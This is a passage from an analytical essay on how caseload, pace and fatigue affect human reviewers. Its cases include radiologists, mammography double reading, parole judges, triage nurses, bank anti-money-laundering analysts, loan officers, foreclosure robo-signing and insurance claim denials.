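Two studies of radiologists' routine work did not find more errors on scans that were read faster. Yee's *Neuroradiology exam reading errors slow workflow, boost shift volume* describes a study in which errors on brain and spine scans were associated with busier shifts but also with longer reading times. AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* describes a comparison in which 27 CT scans with disputed reports had taken an average of 25.8 minutes, against 25.0 minutes for other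 scans. Neither result shows that rushing is harmless, because difficult scans take longer and are easier to get wrong, which can hide the harm from rushing through the rest.

Limited evidence also links errors to daily volume. *The ins and outs of errors in oncology imaging* cites research that found significantly more errors among radiologists who read over 20 CT scans of the chest, abdomen and pelvis in a day. Its own survey covered 35 radiologists in southern France, 80% of whom interpreted more than 20 CT scans of some kind in a four-hour shift.

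### Two readers for every mammogram

In the English breast screening programme, two specialists examine each woman's mammograms and decide whether to recall her for further tests. If they disagree, a third reader or a group usually decides. The software presents the images in batches, which both readers normally work through in the same order. If attention fades during a batch, as it does in the laboratory studies of vigilance, both readers will be least attentive to the same women's images.

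This suggested a simple remedy, having the second reader go through the cases in reverse order. According to the trial's protocol, *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*, the researchers hoped this would find more cancers. They ran the trial for a year at 46 centres with more than a million women. The results, published in 2016, showed that reversing the order did not increase the number of cancers detected.

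This is weaker evidence against fatigue than it sounds. Suppose each reader misses 20% of cancers in the first half of a batch and 40% in the second, and the centre recalls any woman whose cancer either reader spotted. If the readers miss cancers independently and use the same order, the centre misses 4% in the first half and 16% in the second, or 10% overall. If they use opposite orders, each woman gets one fresh reader and one tired one, and the centre misses 8%. So even if fatigue doubled each reader's miss rate, using opposite orders would lower the centre's miss rate by only two percentage points. The batches were also short, with a median of 35 women, which takes about 20 minutes at the median reading time of 36 seconds.

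In the same example, one fresh reader misses 20% of cancers, but two miss only 4%. Real programmes gain less because some cancers are hard for anyone to see. In most of the English centres, the second reader could also see the first one's decision and might defer to it. Arbitration limits the extra false alarms, since a reader who alone suspects cancer has to convince somebody else. Double reading takes at least twice as much reading, so an office that added second readers without hiring anyone would halve the time each reader has for an examination.

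### Fewer recalls late in a session

The trial's software recorded when each reader made each decision. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) used these times in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* to follow 360 readers through up to 200 women's mammograms without a break of 20 minutes or more. They analysed only the decisions of first readers, who judged the mammograms without a colleague's opinion.

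| Position since the last break | Women recalled | Average time per woman |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 4.66% | 74 seconds |
| 100th | 3.69% | 61 seconds |
| 200th | 3.24% | 55 seconds |

Readers became faster and recalled fewer women, but the cancer detection rate did not change significantly. Recalls also fell when readers worked through the batches in reverse, so the order of the patients cannot explain the drop.

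Recalls can fall far without many missed cancers because most recalled women are healthy. At the start of a session, readers recalled about 47 women per 1,000, while screening found cancer in about eight per 1,000. A reader who becomes slightly less willing to recall women will drop the weakest suspicions, few of which are cancers. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues explain their results this way, and they found no matching loss in readers' ability to tell cancers from healthy tissue.

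Still, a stricter criterion should cause readers to miss more cancers. In the signal detection model, a reader who initially caught 75% of cancers and became strict enough to produce this fall in recalls would then catch about 69%. The English data are compatible with a loss of that size. The estimated odds of detecting a cancer fell by 0.2% with every five women, which compounds to about 8% over 200 women (95% interval from a 21% fall to a 3% rise).

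A Norwegian study of 148 radiologists and 610,104 women found that cancer detection fell by 5% over the first 100 cases. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues treat this as a partial contrast with the English results, but the English estimate for 100 cases is about 4%, so the two countries may not differ. In Norway, false recalls fell by ten per 1,000 women and detected cancers by 0.2 per 1,000, or one fewer cancer detected for every 50 healthy women spared further tests. Some people would accept that trade-off and others would not, but it is a different problem from readers no longer examining the images.

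Taylor-Phillips and colleagues recommend letting readers choose how long their sessions last. Their evidence supports this better than it would support compulsory sessions of 200 cases, because readers who felt tired could stop. Those who reached the 200th case may have been the ones who still felt alert.

### Parole rulings between meals

*Decision fatigue* is the idea that making decisions is tiring and makes later decisions worse. Unlike the vigilance decrement, it is attributed to weighing up cases rather than watching for a signal. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) provides the best-known evidence, from 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli parole judges over 50 days. The judges heard 14 to 35 cases a day, at about six minutes each, and stopped for a morning snack and for lunch. They granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session and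 almost none at the end, and the rate returned to about 65% after each break.

Danziger and colleagues suggested that tired judges fall back on the easier choice of refusing the prisoner's request. Refusals took 5.2 minutes on average and approvals took 7.4, and the written verdicts for refusals were about half as long. The severity of the crime and the prisoner's record did not explain the pattern.

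The main dispute is whether the cases came in random order. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard interviewed people involved in the hearings and replied in 2011 that the order was not random. Prisoners without a lawyer usually went last in a session and were less likely to get parole. Danziger and colleagues answered that the decline remained after they accounted for lawyers. However, Glöckner points out in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* (2016) that they did not say whether it remained as large.

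Glöckner added an objection that holds even if the order of cases is random. He simulated a judge who never tires but avoids starting a long case just before a break. Approvals take longer, so they are less likely to fit into the remaining time. With five minutes left, only 12% of the cases that would end in approval still fit, compared with 46% of those that would end in refusal. If 36% of all cases would end in approval, only about 13% of those that still fit would. The judge saves the longer cases for after the break, which raises the approval rate then.

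This simulated judge has to guess how long a case will take, but Danziger and colleagues say the real judges knew nothing about upcoming cases. When Glöckner removed the foresight, the decline disappeared. It came back, still without foresight, when he dropped the last 5% of cases in each session, as the original study had done for its graph, and let each ruling resemble the one before. He also thought the original effect of nearly two standard deviations was implausibly large, given that a replication of mental depletion in 23 laboratories had found almost no effect.

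Two of the original researchers later studied new data from the same parole boards. In *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025) analysed 804 rulings without dropping the final cases, and found that favourable rulings fell from about 60% to about 30% over a session. The prisoners' recorded characteristics were similar early and late in a session, and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for lawyers. They also tested several of Glöckner's predictions and found little sign that session planning was the main cause.

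The smaller effect is more believable than the original one. Part of the difference may come from postponements. Danziger and colleagues counted them as refusals, and they made up 48% of that category, while Meier and colleagues left out cases that the board had postponed for administrative reasons. A judge who is short of time before lunch could easily postpone a case without being tired.

Meier and colleagues also estimate that each percentage point added to a prisoner's chance of parole lowered the chance of returning to prison by 0.6 percentage points. If so, the extra refusals late in a session did harm. The estimate assumes that a prisoner's place in the queue affected later crime only through the parole decision, so it fails if the order was not effectively random.

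### A test on telephone nurses

In *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers can find decision fatigue in almost any pattern. Studies have used it to explain why doctors prescribed more antibiotics and opioids late in the day, and also why surgeons booked fewer operations. In the surgical study, by some of the same researchers, surgeons at an orthopaedic clinic booked operations for about 40% of the patients they saw first in a half-day and 20% of those they saw last. But clinics schedule patients in advance, so the early patients may have been more likely candidates for surgery.

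Andersson and colleagues fixed their predictions and methods before seeing the data, to avoid choosing an explanation afterwards. They studied nurses on a Swedish medical advice line, who use a five-point scale to rate how urgently each caller needs care. They predicted that tired nurses would rate calls as more urgent, as the safe choice, and would more often choose their own most common rating for that kind of complaint.

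The best comparison came from the early afternoon, when two shifts overlapped. Nurses on the morning shift had worked for 6.5 hours on average and taken about 26 calls, while those on the afternoon shift had worked for 36 minutes and taken about four. Calls went to the two groups more or less at random. Andersson and colleagues also compared calls just before a break with calls just after it.

| Tired nurses compared with fresh ones | Urgency rating, in standard deviations | Odds of choosing the usual rating |
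|---|---|---|
| End of one shift against start of another | 0.05 higher | 7% higher |
| Before a break against after it | 0.04 lower | 9% lower |

None of these differences was clearly distinguishable from zero. Andersson and colleagues report that the data were at least 22 times more likely if fatigue had no effect than if it had the predicted one. That ratio overstates the evidence for no effect, because they defined the predicted effect in a way that gave most of the weight to effects far larger than anyone would expect. In the shift comparison, the interval for urgency ran from zero to a tenth of a standard deviation, which is compatible with a small effect but rules out anything like the drop among the parole judges.

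The same records show that the ordinary method can easily mislead. Nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at around 8 a.m. and 21.1% at around midnight. People who ring a nurse at midnight probably have more urgent problems, and their local clinic is closed, but a researcher with only these figures might have reported fatigue.

The study has no correct answers to compare the ratings with, so it cannot rule out errors that leave the average rating unchanged. The nurses also had software to guide them through each call.

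### Too fast and too long

The nurses had worked for a long time but not especially fast. They took about 21 calls in a typical shift, with nearly five minutes between calls, partly for paperwork. The radiologists in Lu and colleagues' study had too little time for each scan, however rested they were. In studies that varied both pace and duration, long sessions seem to do the most harm when the pace is also high. In an airport study that Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe, the performance of 22 baggage screeners declined little over a session at low or medium workloads but more clearly at high workloads. AuntMinnieEurope's *Radiology interpretation performance may slip late in sessions* describes a review of five sets of reading experiments. The largest late decline came when readers had 100 chest CT scans and limited time for each. Sessions of 27 to 50 mammograms showed no such decline.

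*Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists* describes a hospital where senior staff corrected emergency radiology reports no more often at night than by day. Radiologists there wrote about 20 reports an hour at night and 26 by day, were not allowed to work more than 12 hours in a row, and had a day's rest before a night shift. The slower pace at night or the day's rest could explain the result.

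Very long shifts may still be a problem at any pace. *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging* cites research in which radiologists' errors came nine hours into the shift on average and peaked between the tenth and twelfth hours. It also cites research that found major discrepancies in 0.14% of X-ray, ultrasound and CT examinations overnight and 0.13% by day, a difference of one per 10,000.

A manager who wants 80 scans read can therefore do harm by allowing too little time per scan or by making the shift too long. Four hours would allow three minutes per scan, while eight would allow six minutes but put half the scans later in the day. There is better evidence that halving the time does harm than that the extra four hours do, at least if the radiologist can take breaks. That may no longer be true by the tenth hour, and adding a second radiologist would be a safer way to find the time.

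## Money-laundering alerts in banks

The law requires banks to look for signs of money laundering, the disguising of criminal income as legitimate money, and to report suspicious transactions to a government agency. In the United States, banks send *suspicious activity reports* to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). Unlike breast screening programmes, banks seldom learn whether they judged a case correctly.

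### From a payment to a report

Suppose a customer makes several cash deposits just under $10,000, the amount above which US banks must report cash transactions. A rule in the bank's monitoring software detects this pattern and creates an alert. The money has usually moved by then, because most banks feed transactions into the software in daily, weekly or monthly batches.

*The Future of Transaction Monitoring* (Redhead, 2021) draws on 63 interviews to describe how a large bank reviews an alert. A first-level analyst, often a recent graduate in a country with lower wages, closes the alert if it is obviously harmless. Otherwise, a second-level investigator checks whether there are real grounds for concern and may ask the customer or another bank for information. A third-level investigator, often with a police or military background, investigates the remaining alerts and recommends whether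 to report them. The bank's money laundering reporting officer files any report.

Staff at any of the three levels can close an alert. If a first-level analyst wrongly escalates one, a more experienced colleague will probably notice, but nobody looks again at a wrongly closed alert unless the bank rechecks a sample. The procedure therefore protects much better against needless reports than against missed crimes.

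Official estimates of review time leave out the first look at an alert because FinCEN lacked the data. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2020), a notice about paperwork, FinCEN assumed 20 minutes to decide whether to report a case and another 25 to document a decision not to file. Its average across the stages it counted is about two hours per report. The Bank Policy Institute (2024), which represents large banks, surveyed 15 members and put the average at 21.4 hours. It divided all the hours of staff who handled alerts, investigations and reports by the number of reports. Much of the difference is probably time spent on alerts that did not lead to a report, although the institute also has an interest in showing that the rules are expensive.

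### How many alerts lead anywhere

The most useful public figures on volume are old. The Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness*, a 2018 survey of 19 banks, found that they had reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed over 640,000 suspicious activity reports. Banks in the survey filed reports on an average of 42% of the cases they opened. At banks that kept track, law enforcement followed up a median of 4% of reports. These figures give a rough picture of what happens to 1,000 alerts:

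| Stage | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| Alerts | 1,000 |
| Cases opened for fuller review | 95 |
| Suspicious activity reports | 40 |
| Reports that law enforcement followed up | 1 or 2 |

FinCEN points out that the survey counted only money-laundering alerts but included reports of fraud, so the true yield of the alerts could be lower. It could also be higher, since several alerts can end up in one report. In 2019, 12,148 US financial institutions filed 2.75 million reports, nearly half of which came from ten institutions.

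Redhead gives similar figures internationally, with 2% to 10% of alerts leading to a report and "false positive" rates of about 70% to 95%. These ranges come from consultancies' surveys and interviewees' estimates. An estimated 50% to 60% of the alerts that bank staff raise themselves lead to a report, because someone has already checked that the suspicion makes sense.

The term "false positive" is misleading in banking. It normally means an alert about something innocent, but banks use it when investigators found the activity neither unusual nor suspicious. Nobody has established that the customers were innocent, and as one specialist told Redhead, "launderers don't leave a calling card." Banks also use the share of alerts that lead to a report to estimate their true positives, which treats every unreported alert as false.

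A team that closed nearly every alert unread would therefore record a very high false positive rate, and its managers might blame the software. Even a careful analyst may close an alert about a real launderer, because each bank sees only the part of a scheme that passes through its own accounts. Filing a report doesn't prove that the customer is guilty, either. Still, most alerts probably involve harmless activity, and analysts who know this have reason to want stronger evidence before they escalate one, as signal detection theory predicts.

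### Too many alerts for the staff

Three enforcement cases show what banks do when they have too few people to examine suspicious activity. CommunityBank of Texas left three analysts struggling to review about 100 alerts a day each, according to Money Laundering News' *FinCEN Assesses Civil Penalty Against CommunityBank of Texas for AML Program Weaknesses* (2021). At that rate, an analyst has less than five minutes per alert in an eight-hour day. The bank admitted major failings, and FinCEN imposed an $8 million penalty. The OCC (2021), a federal bank regulator, found that the bank had failed to file complete reports on time for about $100 million of suspicious activity. Outside examiners had approved the bank's programme throughout the five years in question.

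Of the three cases, this one best fits the usual account of overload. But we cannot tell from a dollar total how many suspicious alerts the analysts wrongly closed, or how many more they would have caught with 50 alerts a day. Regulators also issue such orders only against banks whose monitoring failed, and other banks may have given their analysts just as many alerts without missing much.

US Bank limited the number of alerts to keep its staff's workload down. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) says the bank used 22 searches to find suspicious transactions and capped the number of alerts from the six that produced the most. The bank had about 30 investigators in 2012, when its assets exceeded $340 billion. An employee's notes recorded that the number of alerts worked was increasingly "based solely on staffing levels."

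The bank tested samples of alerts from just below the cut-off, which gave it some idea of what it was missing. In November 2011, staff concluded that about half of the transactions they had reviewed in these tests over the past year had led to a suspicious activity report. That is more than ten times the overall yield in the Bank Policy Institute's survey. Some employees wanted to investigate more alerts, but the bank stopped the tests in April 2012.

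Every monitoring system has to filter out some activity, and hospitals have had good reason to switch off useless drug alerts. US Bank's mistake was to keep its limits on alerts after its own tests showed that it was discarding useful ones. The 50% figure probably does not apply to all the discarded alerts, because the tests covered only the transactions closest to the cut-off, which were likely the most suspicious.

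US Bank also failed to review many of the alerts its system did produce. In June 2013, a check of wire transfers found that more than 57,000 customers, perhaps including duplicates, had triggered alerts. The bank had reviewed fewer than 100 of them for suspicious activity. Even at five minutes per customer, 30 investigators would have needed about 20 working days to review all 57,000.

When the bank later re-examined a sample of periods, mostly in 2013 and 2014, it filed 1,528 late reports on over $318 million of activity that suppressing alerts had hidden from investigators. These reports are good evidence that the limits hid suspicious activity, but they don't show how carefully investigators reviewed the alerts they did receive, because nobody had looked at these transactions. FinCEN also fined the bank's former chief operational risk officer $450,000.

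TD Bank avoided even more alerts by not monitoring most transactions. From January 2018 to April 2024, 92% of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, went unmonitored, according to a Justice Department statement quoted by the legal blog NYU Compliance & Enforcement. The department said the bank had put off work on its monitoring programme to keep costs flat. FinCEN found that the bank had failed to report thousands of suspicious transactions worth about $1.5 billion.

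TD Bank also struggled to handle suspicious activity it knew about. Mondaq's *TD Bank to Pay Historic $3 Billion Over AML Compliance Violations* describes an understaffed department that hired people without relevant experience, failed to train them, and left thousands of suspicious activities unresolved for years. Understaffing, poor training and inadequate monitoring could each have caused missed reports, so the totals do not measure how much harm the workload did.

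A bank's records can look better as its monitoring gets worse. If the bank raises its alert thresholds, analysts have more time for each alert, the backlog shrinks, and a larger share of alerts may lead to reports. Estimating how much laundering the bank misses also requires sampling transactions that produced no alert.

### When banks report too much

Fines for missed reports give banks a reason to report too much. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, models a bank that pays a fine if the government uncovers laundering the bank did not report, but pays none for reporting an innocent customer. The bank pays to examine each transaction and then decides whether to report it, but cannot tell the government how suspicious the transaction seems.

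Even a transaction that looks innocent could be laundering. The bank will therefore report it anyway if

cost of a report < chance that it is laundering × chance that the government finds out × fine

Suppose 1% of transactions are laundering and a bank judges correctly 90% of the time whether a transaction is laundering. About 11% of transactions will look suspicious, and one in 12 of those will be laundering, compared with about one in 900 of the others. If a report costs $100 and the government would uncover 5% of unreported laundering, the bank saves money by reporting even innocent-looking transactions once the fine for each uncovered case exceeds about $1.8 million. The bank then reports everything, and only one report in 100 concerns laundering. That is the same rate as among all transactions, so investigators learn nothing from the fact that a transaction was reported.

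If the fine is very low, however, the bank saves money by not examining transactions at all. In this example, if examining a transaction costs $20, the fine must be at least about $68,000 to make examining worthwhile. Takáts recommends keeping fines within the useful range, and suggests charging banks a fee for each report so that they bear some of the cost of needless ones. The model also implies that fines should fall when the government investigates more, because the bank responds to the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it.

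Redhead found that banks under regulatory pressure tend to report defensively. If an analyst faces the same incentives, reporting alerts can become as automatic as closing them. An analyst who reports every doubtful alert will rarely get into trouble for missing one, but the police then have to work out which ones are suspicious.

Takáts offers some evidence from the United States. Fines rose sharply from the late 1990s, and the annual number of reports from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year from 1997 to 2000 and 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004. But money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. This fits the model but supports it only weakly, because prosecutors' priorities may have changed, particularly after the attacks of September 2001. The count also includes only cases in which laundering was the most serious offence, so it might leave out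 a drug dealer convicted of trafficking with the help of such a report.

Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) ran a better test in *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, which followed 736 Italian banks in 2012 and 2013. Regulators inspected 325 of them, and the researchers compared these with similar uninspected banks before and after the inspection. An inspection led banks to file about 18% more reports, mainly when regulators followed it with disciplinary action. High-risk reports increased too, including those rated high-risk by the government agency that received them, which suggests that banks were not filing the extra reports only to protect themselves.

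The simple averages for inspected banks are less reassuring. Reports the agency rated high-risk rose from about 12 to 19 per bank per quarter, while those it rated low-risk rose from about 10 to 21, so the high-risk share fell from 55% to 47%. A few very large banks dominate these averages, which also do not adjust for other changes, so the averages are poor evidence of what inspections caused. They do show that investigators can receive a larger number of useful reports even as those reports become a smaller share of the total.

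The Italian results are consistent with Takáts's model, which predicts that more pressure improves reporting until the fines become excessive. Italian banks may not have reached that point. Given these results, a growing number of reports is not enough to conclude that their quality is falling.

The people who receive the reports also have too many to use. Redhead cites a 2017 survey by the European police agency Europol, in which only about 10% of reports were likely to have immediate value to an investigation. Former senior police officials have put the share at 1% to 2%. But an unused report could still be a good one, because police may lack the staff to follow it up or have other priorities.

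### Letting software sort the alerts

Handling an alert costs far more than producing it, so banks have a strong reason to automate the initial review. By 2021, some were using machine learning to rank alerts and test their monitoring rules, and Redhead's interviewees said this reduced the number of low-value alerts. Regulators in several financial centres encouraged such experiments, but the regulators' uncertainty about how far to go slowed adoption. Their examiners checked, among other things, that a bank could explain how its monitoring worked and reproduce the results.

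Banks also have a reason to keep an inferior system. If a new one finds suspicious patterns that the old one missed, the bank may have to re-examine several years of transactions. A regulator could reduce this risk by saying in advance how it will treat such discoveries.

A filter that learns from analysts' past decisions could repeat their mistakes, just as one that learns from doctors' overrides could. The bank would have to keep sending analysts a random sample of the alerts the filter rejected to find out whether it was discarding real laundering.

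### The missing study of caseloads

Little public data links analysts' caseloads to missed laundering. Redhead reports that first-level work can become formulaic and that analysts' sensitivity to risk can decline over time. One former investigator compared the work to "drinking from a fire hose" and said that managers cared about throughput. These accounts are useful for understanding the job, but a bank can't use them to determine whether 40 alerts a day would be safer than 100.

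A bank could test whether heavier caseloads cause analysts to miss more laundering by randomly assigning them different daily caseloads for several weeks. It would add test alerts to every queue, using old alerts that had led to convictions, with the names and dates changed. Independent investigators would also recheck a sample of the analysts' decisions without seeing the original verdicts, to measure both needless escalations and misses. Detecting a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 70% would take about 290 test alerts at each caseload, and more if a few analysts handled most of them. The test alerts might be easier to catch than the ones banks usually miss, because they come from cases where the launderers were caught.

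Regulators could use the reviews they already order to check whether analysts are overloaded. When a bank re-examines alerts closed years earlier, it could record how many alerts the analyst handled on the day each one was closed. If the same analyst wrongly closed a larger share of similar alerts on busy days than on quiet ones, that would be much better evidence of overload than the size of a fine.

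## Loan approvals, foreclosure affidavits and insurance denials

Lending decisions are a better place to look for the effects of fatigue and workload than money-laundering alerts, because a bank learns whether a borrower repaid but seldom learns whether it was right to close an alert. When a borrower asks to change the terms of an existing loan, the bank can learn this even if it refuses, because the borrower still owes the money.

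### Credit officers at midday

In *Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue*, Baer and Schnall (2021) studied requests for easier terms from companies that were struggling to repay a large bank. In March 2016 the bank's software automatically decided about 65,000 straightforward requests and left the harder ones to people. Baer and Schnall analysed 26,501 decisions by the 30 full-time officers in the department responsible. The officers handled an average of 46 requests a day each and approved 40% of them. The table shows the estimated chance that they would approve the same typical request at different times.

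| Time of decision | Chance of approval |
|---|---|
| Before 11 a.m. | 36.3% |
| 11 a.m. to noon | 33.2% |
| Noon to 1 p.m. | 32.3% |
| 1 to 2 p.m. | 32.1% |
| 2 to 3 p.m. | 34.0% |
| 3 to 4 p.m. | 36.5% |
| 4 to 5 p.m. | 35.5% |
| After 5 p.m. | 32.5% |

If tiredness caused this pattern, it made officers refuse more, which is the opposite of rubber-stamp approval. Baer and Schnall call refusal the default because officers refused most requests. Refusals were also slightly quicker, coming an average of 11.2 minutes after the officer's previous decision, compared with 12.9 minutes for approvals. But the bank's records counted a counteroffer as a refusal, and working out a counteroffer may take more thought than approving a request.

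The study avoids some of the problems that critics found in the research on parole judges. Software assigned the requests, so officers could not save the easy ones for later. Borrowers whose requests came up around midday repaid no worse than similar borrowers at other times. The drop remained after Baer and Schnall adjusted for time spent on each case.

The early-afternoon drop in loan approvals is much smaller than the drop among the judges, and it may have little to do with volume. Baer and Schnall did not know when officers took breaks, and did not test whether officers refused more requests after reviewing more cases. Hunger or the hour of the day could produce the same pattern. Which officer handled a request mattered far more. One officer's odds of approving a comparable request were nearly ten times those of a colleague at the same level, while the odds between 1 and 2 p.m. were only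 about 17% lower than in the early morning.

Baer and Schnall calculated that officers would have approved 569 more requests if they had always decided as they did before 11 a.m. About 32 more borrowers would then have repaid, bringing in an extra $509,023 for the month, more than nine times an officer's average monthly salary.

This figure is probably too high. It is based on the assumption that approval itself made borrowers with similar records more likely to repay, but officers may have approved the ones who looked more reliable based on information missing from the database. It also leaves out the cost to the bank of easing the terms. About 40% of the 569 borrowers repaid even after a refusal, so easing the terms for them would have been a pure loss.

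### Busy officers and worse loans

A busy loan officer can also approve a loan that a less hurried one would have refused. Campbell, Loumioti and Wittenberg-Moerman (2018), in *Making Sense of Soft Information*, examined 49,680 loans that a US credit union made between 2005 and 2008. Its officers could depart from the standard credit rules if they explained why. They relied partly on "soft" information, such as a borrower's family situation or the reason for a missed payment, which staff recorded in notes. Campbell and colleagues measured this reliance by the share of words in the notes about such matters.

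The credit union wrote off 2.2% of all the loans, and an increase of one standard deviation in soft information was associated with a rate 0.26 percentage points lower. On an officer's busy days, that difference was 0.23 points smaller, so most of it disappeared. Borrowers were also about 1.2 points more likely to default within 18 months if an officer had approved their loan on a busy day with more soft information than usual.

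Officers used credit scores and debt ratios just as well on busy days as on other days. This suggests that a heavy workload first harms the part of a review that requires interpretation, which is also the hardest to replace with software. Officers with more experience at the credit union were less affected.

The measure of workload is a weak point because Campbell and colleagues called a day busy if the officer wrote unusually many words in the notes. One complicated borrower could therefore make a day count as busy and also be more likely to default. However, they found no systematic difference in credit scores between busy days and others, and the results generally held for call-centre officers, who received applications at random. The data contain only approved loans, so they cannot show whether busy officers also turned away good borrowers.

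Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied a Chinese lender where an AI system recommends whether to lend to a small business, how much, at what interest rate and for how long. An officer chosen at random reviews the recommendation, talks to the applicant online for about 30 minutes and makes the final decision. They compared the profit on 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024 with the estimated profit under the system's recommendations.

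The officers used their own judgment and often overrode the system rather than rubber-stamping its output. The system had recommended refusing 61% of the loans in the sample. The officers' decisions earned an average of 13,153 yuan per loan, compared with an estimated 12,109 under the recommendations, but their changes reduced the profit on about 43% of loans.

During the two busiest periods of the day, the officers' contribution fell by 0.23% of the amount lent. This drop is small compared with the variation between loans, but the officers' average contribution was only 0.21%, so they added almost nothing at those times. Pressure to approve more loans had a larger effect. Their contribution fell by about 0.7% when they were behind their colleagues' approval counts, which the company displayed on a large screen.

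Chen and colleagues had to estimate the profit that the system's recommendations would have produced, assuming, for example, that borrowers would have defaulted just as often with a smaller loan. Such assumptions make the average gain from human review uncertain, but they are less likely to explain why the gain shrank at busy times.

### Ten thousand documents a month

These officers had a real decision to make. In 2010, Americans learned that some mortgage companies had people signing legal documents they had barely examined.

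When a borrower contests a foreclosure in court, the lender can ask the judge to rule without a trial. It supports the request with an *affidavit*, a sworn written statement of what the borrower owes. Jeffrey Stephan led the GMAC Mortgage team that produced these affidavits and other foreclosure papers. In the *Deposition of Jeffrey Stephan* (2009), for a Florida case, he estimated that his team brought him 10,000 documents a month. In the *Oral deposition of Jeffrey D. Stephan* (2010), for a Maine case six months later, he put the number at 6,000 to 8,000 a month, or about 400 a day.

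Four hundred documents in an eight-hour day leave 72 seconds for each. Stephan testified that an affidavit took him five to ten minutes. At five minutes each, he could have completed at most 96 a day.

He said he compared the sums owed with the company's computer records and looked at the due date and the borrower's name. He did not read every paragraph or check that the exhibits, such as the loan contract, were attached. He agreed that he did not know whether anything else in the affidavits was true.

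Several other people handled each document, but they relied on one another. Outside lawyers prepared the affidavit and supplied the figures. Stephan's staff printed it and stamped his name on it without verifying the contents. In the Florida case, he had agreed that he took the documents at face value because his team had checked them. A notary then certified the signature, often a day later, without having watched him sign.

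The practice came to light through Thomas Cox, a retired lawyer who had once worked for lenders. Cox was defending a Maine homeowner, Nicole Bradbury, and followed up on the Florida testimony, according to the ABA Journal's *Humble Maine Home, Ex-Lender Lawyer at Epicenter of Storm Over Defective Docs*. An opposing lawyer asked Cox to use the Maine transcript only in that case, but he refused. According to Mother Jones (2010), he posted it to an email list for consumer lawyers, and a blog soon called Stephan the "New Robo Signer."

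The discovery helped halt foreclosures in 23 states, according to the ABA Journal. The Congressional Research Service's *“Robo-Signing” and Other Alleged Documentation Problems in Judicial and Nonjudicial Foreclosure Processes* describes testimony from JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo employees that raised similar concerns.

The Federal Reserve and three other agencies then reviewed foreclosure processing at 14 mortgage companies. In testimony to the House Financial Services Committee in July 2011, the Federal Reserve described violations of federal and state law and "a pattern of misconduct and negligence." The companies' own audits had failed to find the weaknesses in their foreclosure processing. One of the agencies described foreclosure processes "geared toward speed and quantity, instead of quality and accuracy," in a statement quoted by RISMedia. In February 2012, five of the largest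 mortgage companies, including GMAC's parent, agreed to settle with the federal government and 49 states for about $25 billion.

The examiners also found that the borrowers in their sample were seriously behind on their payments, and that only a small number of the foreclosures should not have gone ahead. So when an affidavit was false, it was probably usually because the signer didn't know the facts they claimed to know, rather than because the borrower hadn't missed payments. Still, a proper check might have caught the mistakes in the cases of the few borrowers who should have kept their homes.

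### Insurance denials at 1.2 seconds each

The health insurer Cigna used software called PxDx to compare the procedure on a claim with the patient's diagnosis. In 2023, ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors had signed about 300,000 denials over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna replied that the process checks simple codes and speeds up payment.

At that rate, all 300,000 denials took 100 hours, less than a third of one doctor's working time over two months. Spending five minutes on each claim would have taken 25,000 hours, or about 75 full-time doctors over the same period. The process needed almost none of the doctors' time, so they were not trying to read the files and falling behind.

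Cigna's reply is partly persuasive. If a test is never justified for a certain diagnosis, a doctor who opens the file may have nothing to add. Examining the rule carefully once and then rechecking a sample of denials would be more useful. But two codes may not show that a patient had an unusual need for the test, or that somebody entered the wrong diagnosis. The speed of the denials does not show how many were wrong.

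Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. Hilton explains in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* that they allege the company rejected hundreds of thousands of claims without the individual examination that state law requires. The judge rejected part of the case but let the plaintiffs amend their complaint.

According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), which the two sides filed in August, Cigna had by then handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The parties proposed October 29, 2026 for the plaintiffs to file their arguments for a class action. The trial date is November 30, 2027. Another class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

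### Overloaded review and empty review

Overloaded reviewers would examine the items properly if they had time. A review is *empty by design* when the procedure does not call for a real examination, so even a reviewer with plenty of time would mostly just sign.

The credit union's busy officers fit the first description, because they normally used soft information well but seem to have used it less well when they had a lot to do. A lighter workload would probably have helped them.

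GMAC's affidavits are closer to the second. Stephan testified that his practice followed company policy and that his pay did not depend on how many documents he signed. A colleague had trained him for three days without written materials, and he had no training in the court procedure the affidavits were for. His monthly total had fallen since the Florida testimony, yet he said he still did the job the same way. This is only weak evidence that volume was not the cause, because even 6,000 documents a month left him less than two minutes for each. But spending five minutes on each of 400 documents a day would take about 33 hours, the work of four or five people. Stephan had a team of 14, so GMAC might have managed a basic check with its existing staff.

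The signatures also served different purposes. A credit officer who approves a loan is meant to exercise judgment. An affidavit is meant to give the court a named person who is accountable for swearing to know the facts, so the signer must have looked at the evidence but need not make a difficult decision. The purpose of the Cigna doctors' signatures is part of the dispute. The plaintiffs say the law requires an individual examination, while a process that only compares codes leaves a doctor little to judge.

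High volume can still lead an organisation to adopt a review procedure that doesn't properly check anything. Foreclosures surged after the housing crash, and checking every document properly would have cost mortgage companies more. Such an organisation can instead automate openly, as the bank in Baer and Schnall's study did when it let software decide about two-thirds of the requests without human approval. The software may be wrong, but customers and regulators at least know to examine it.

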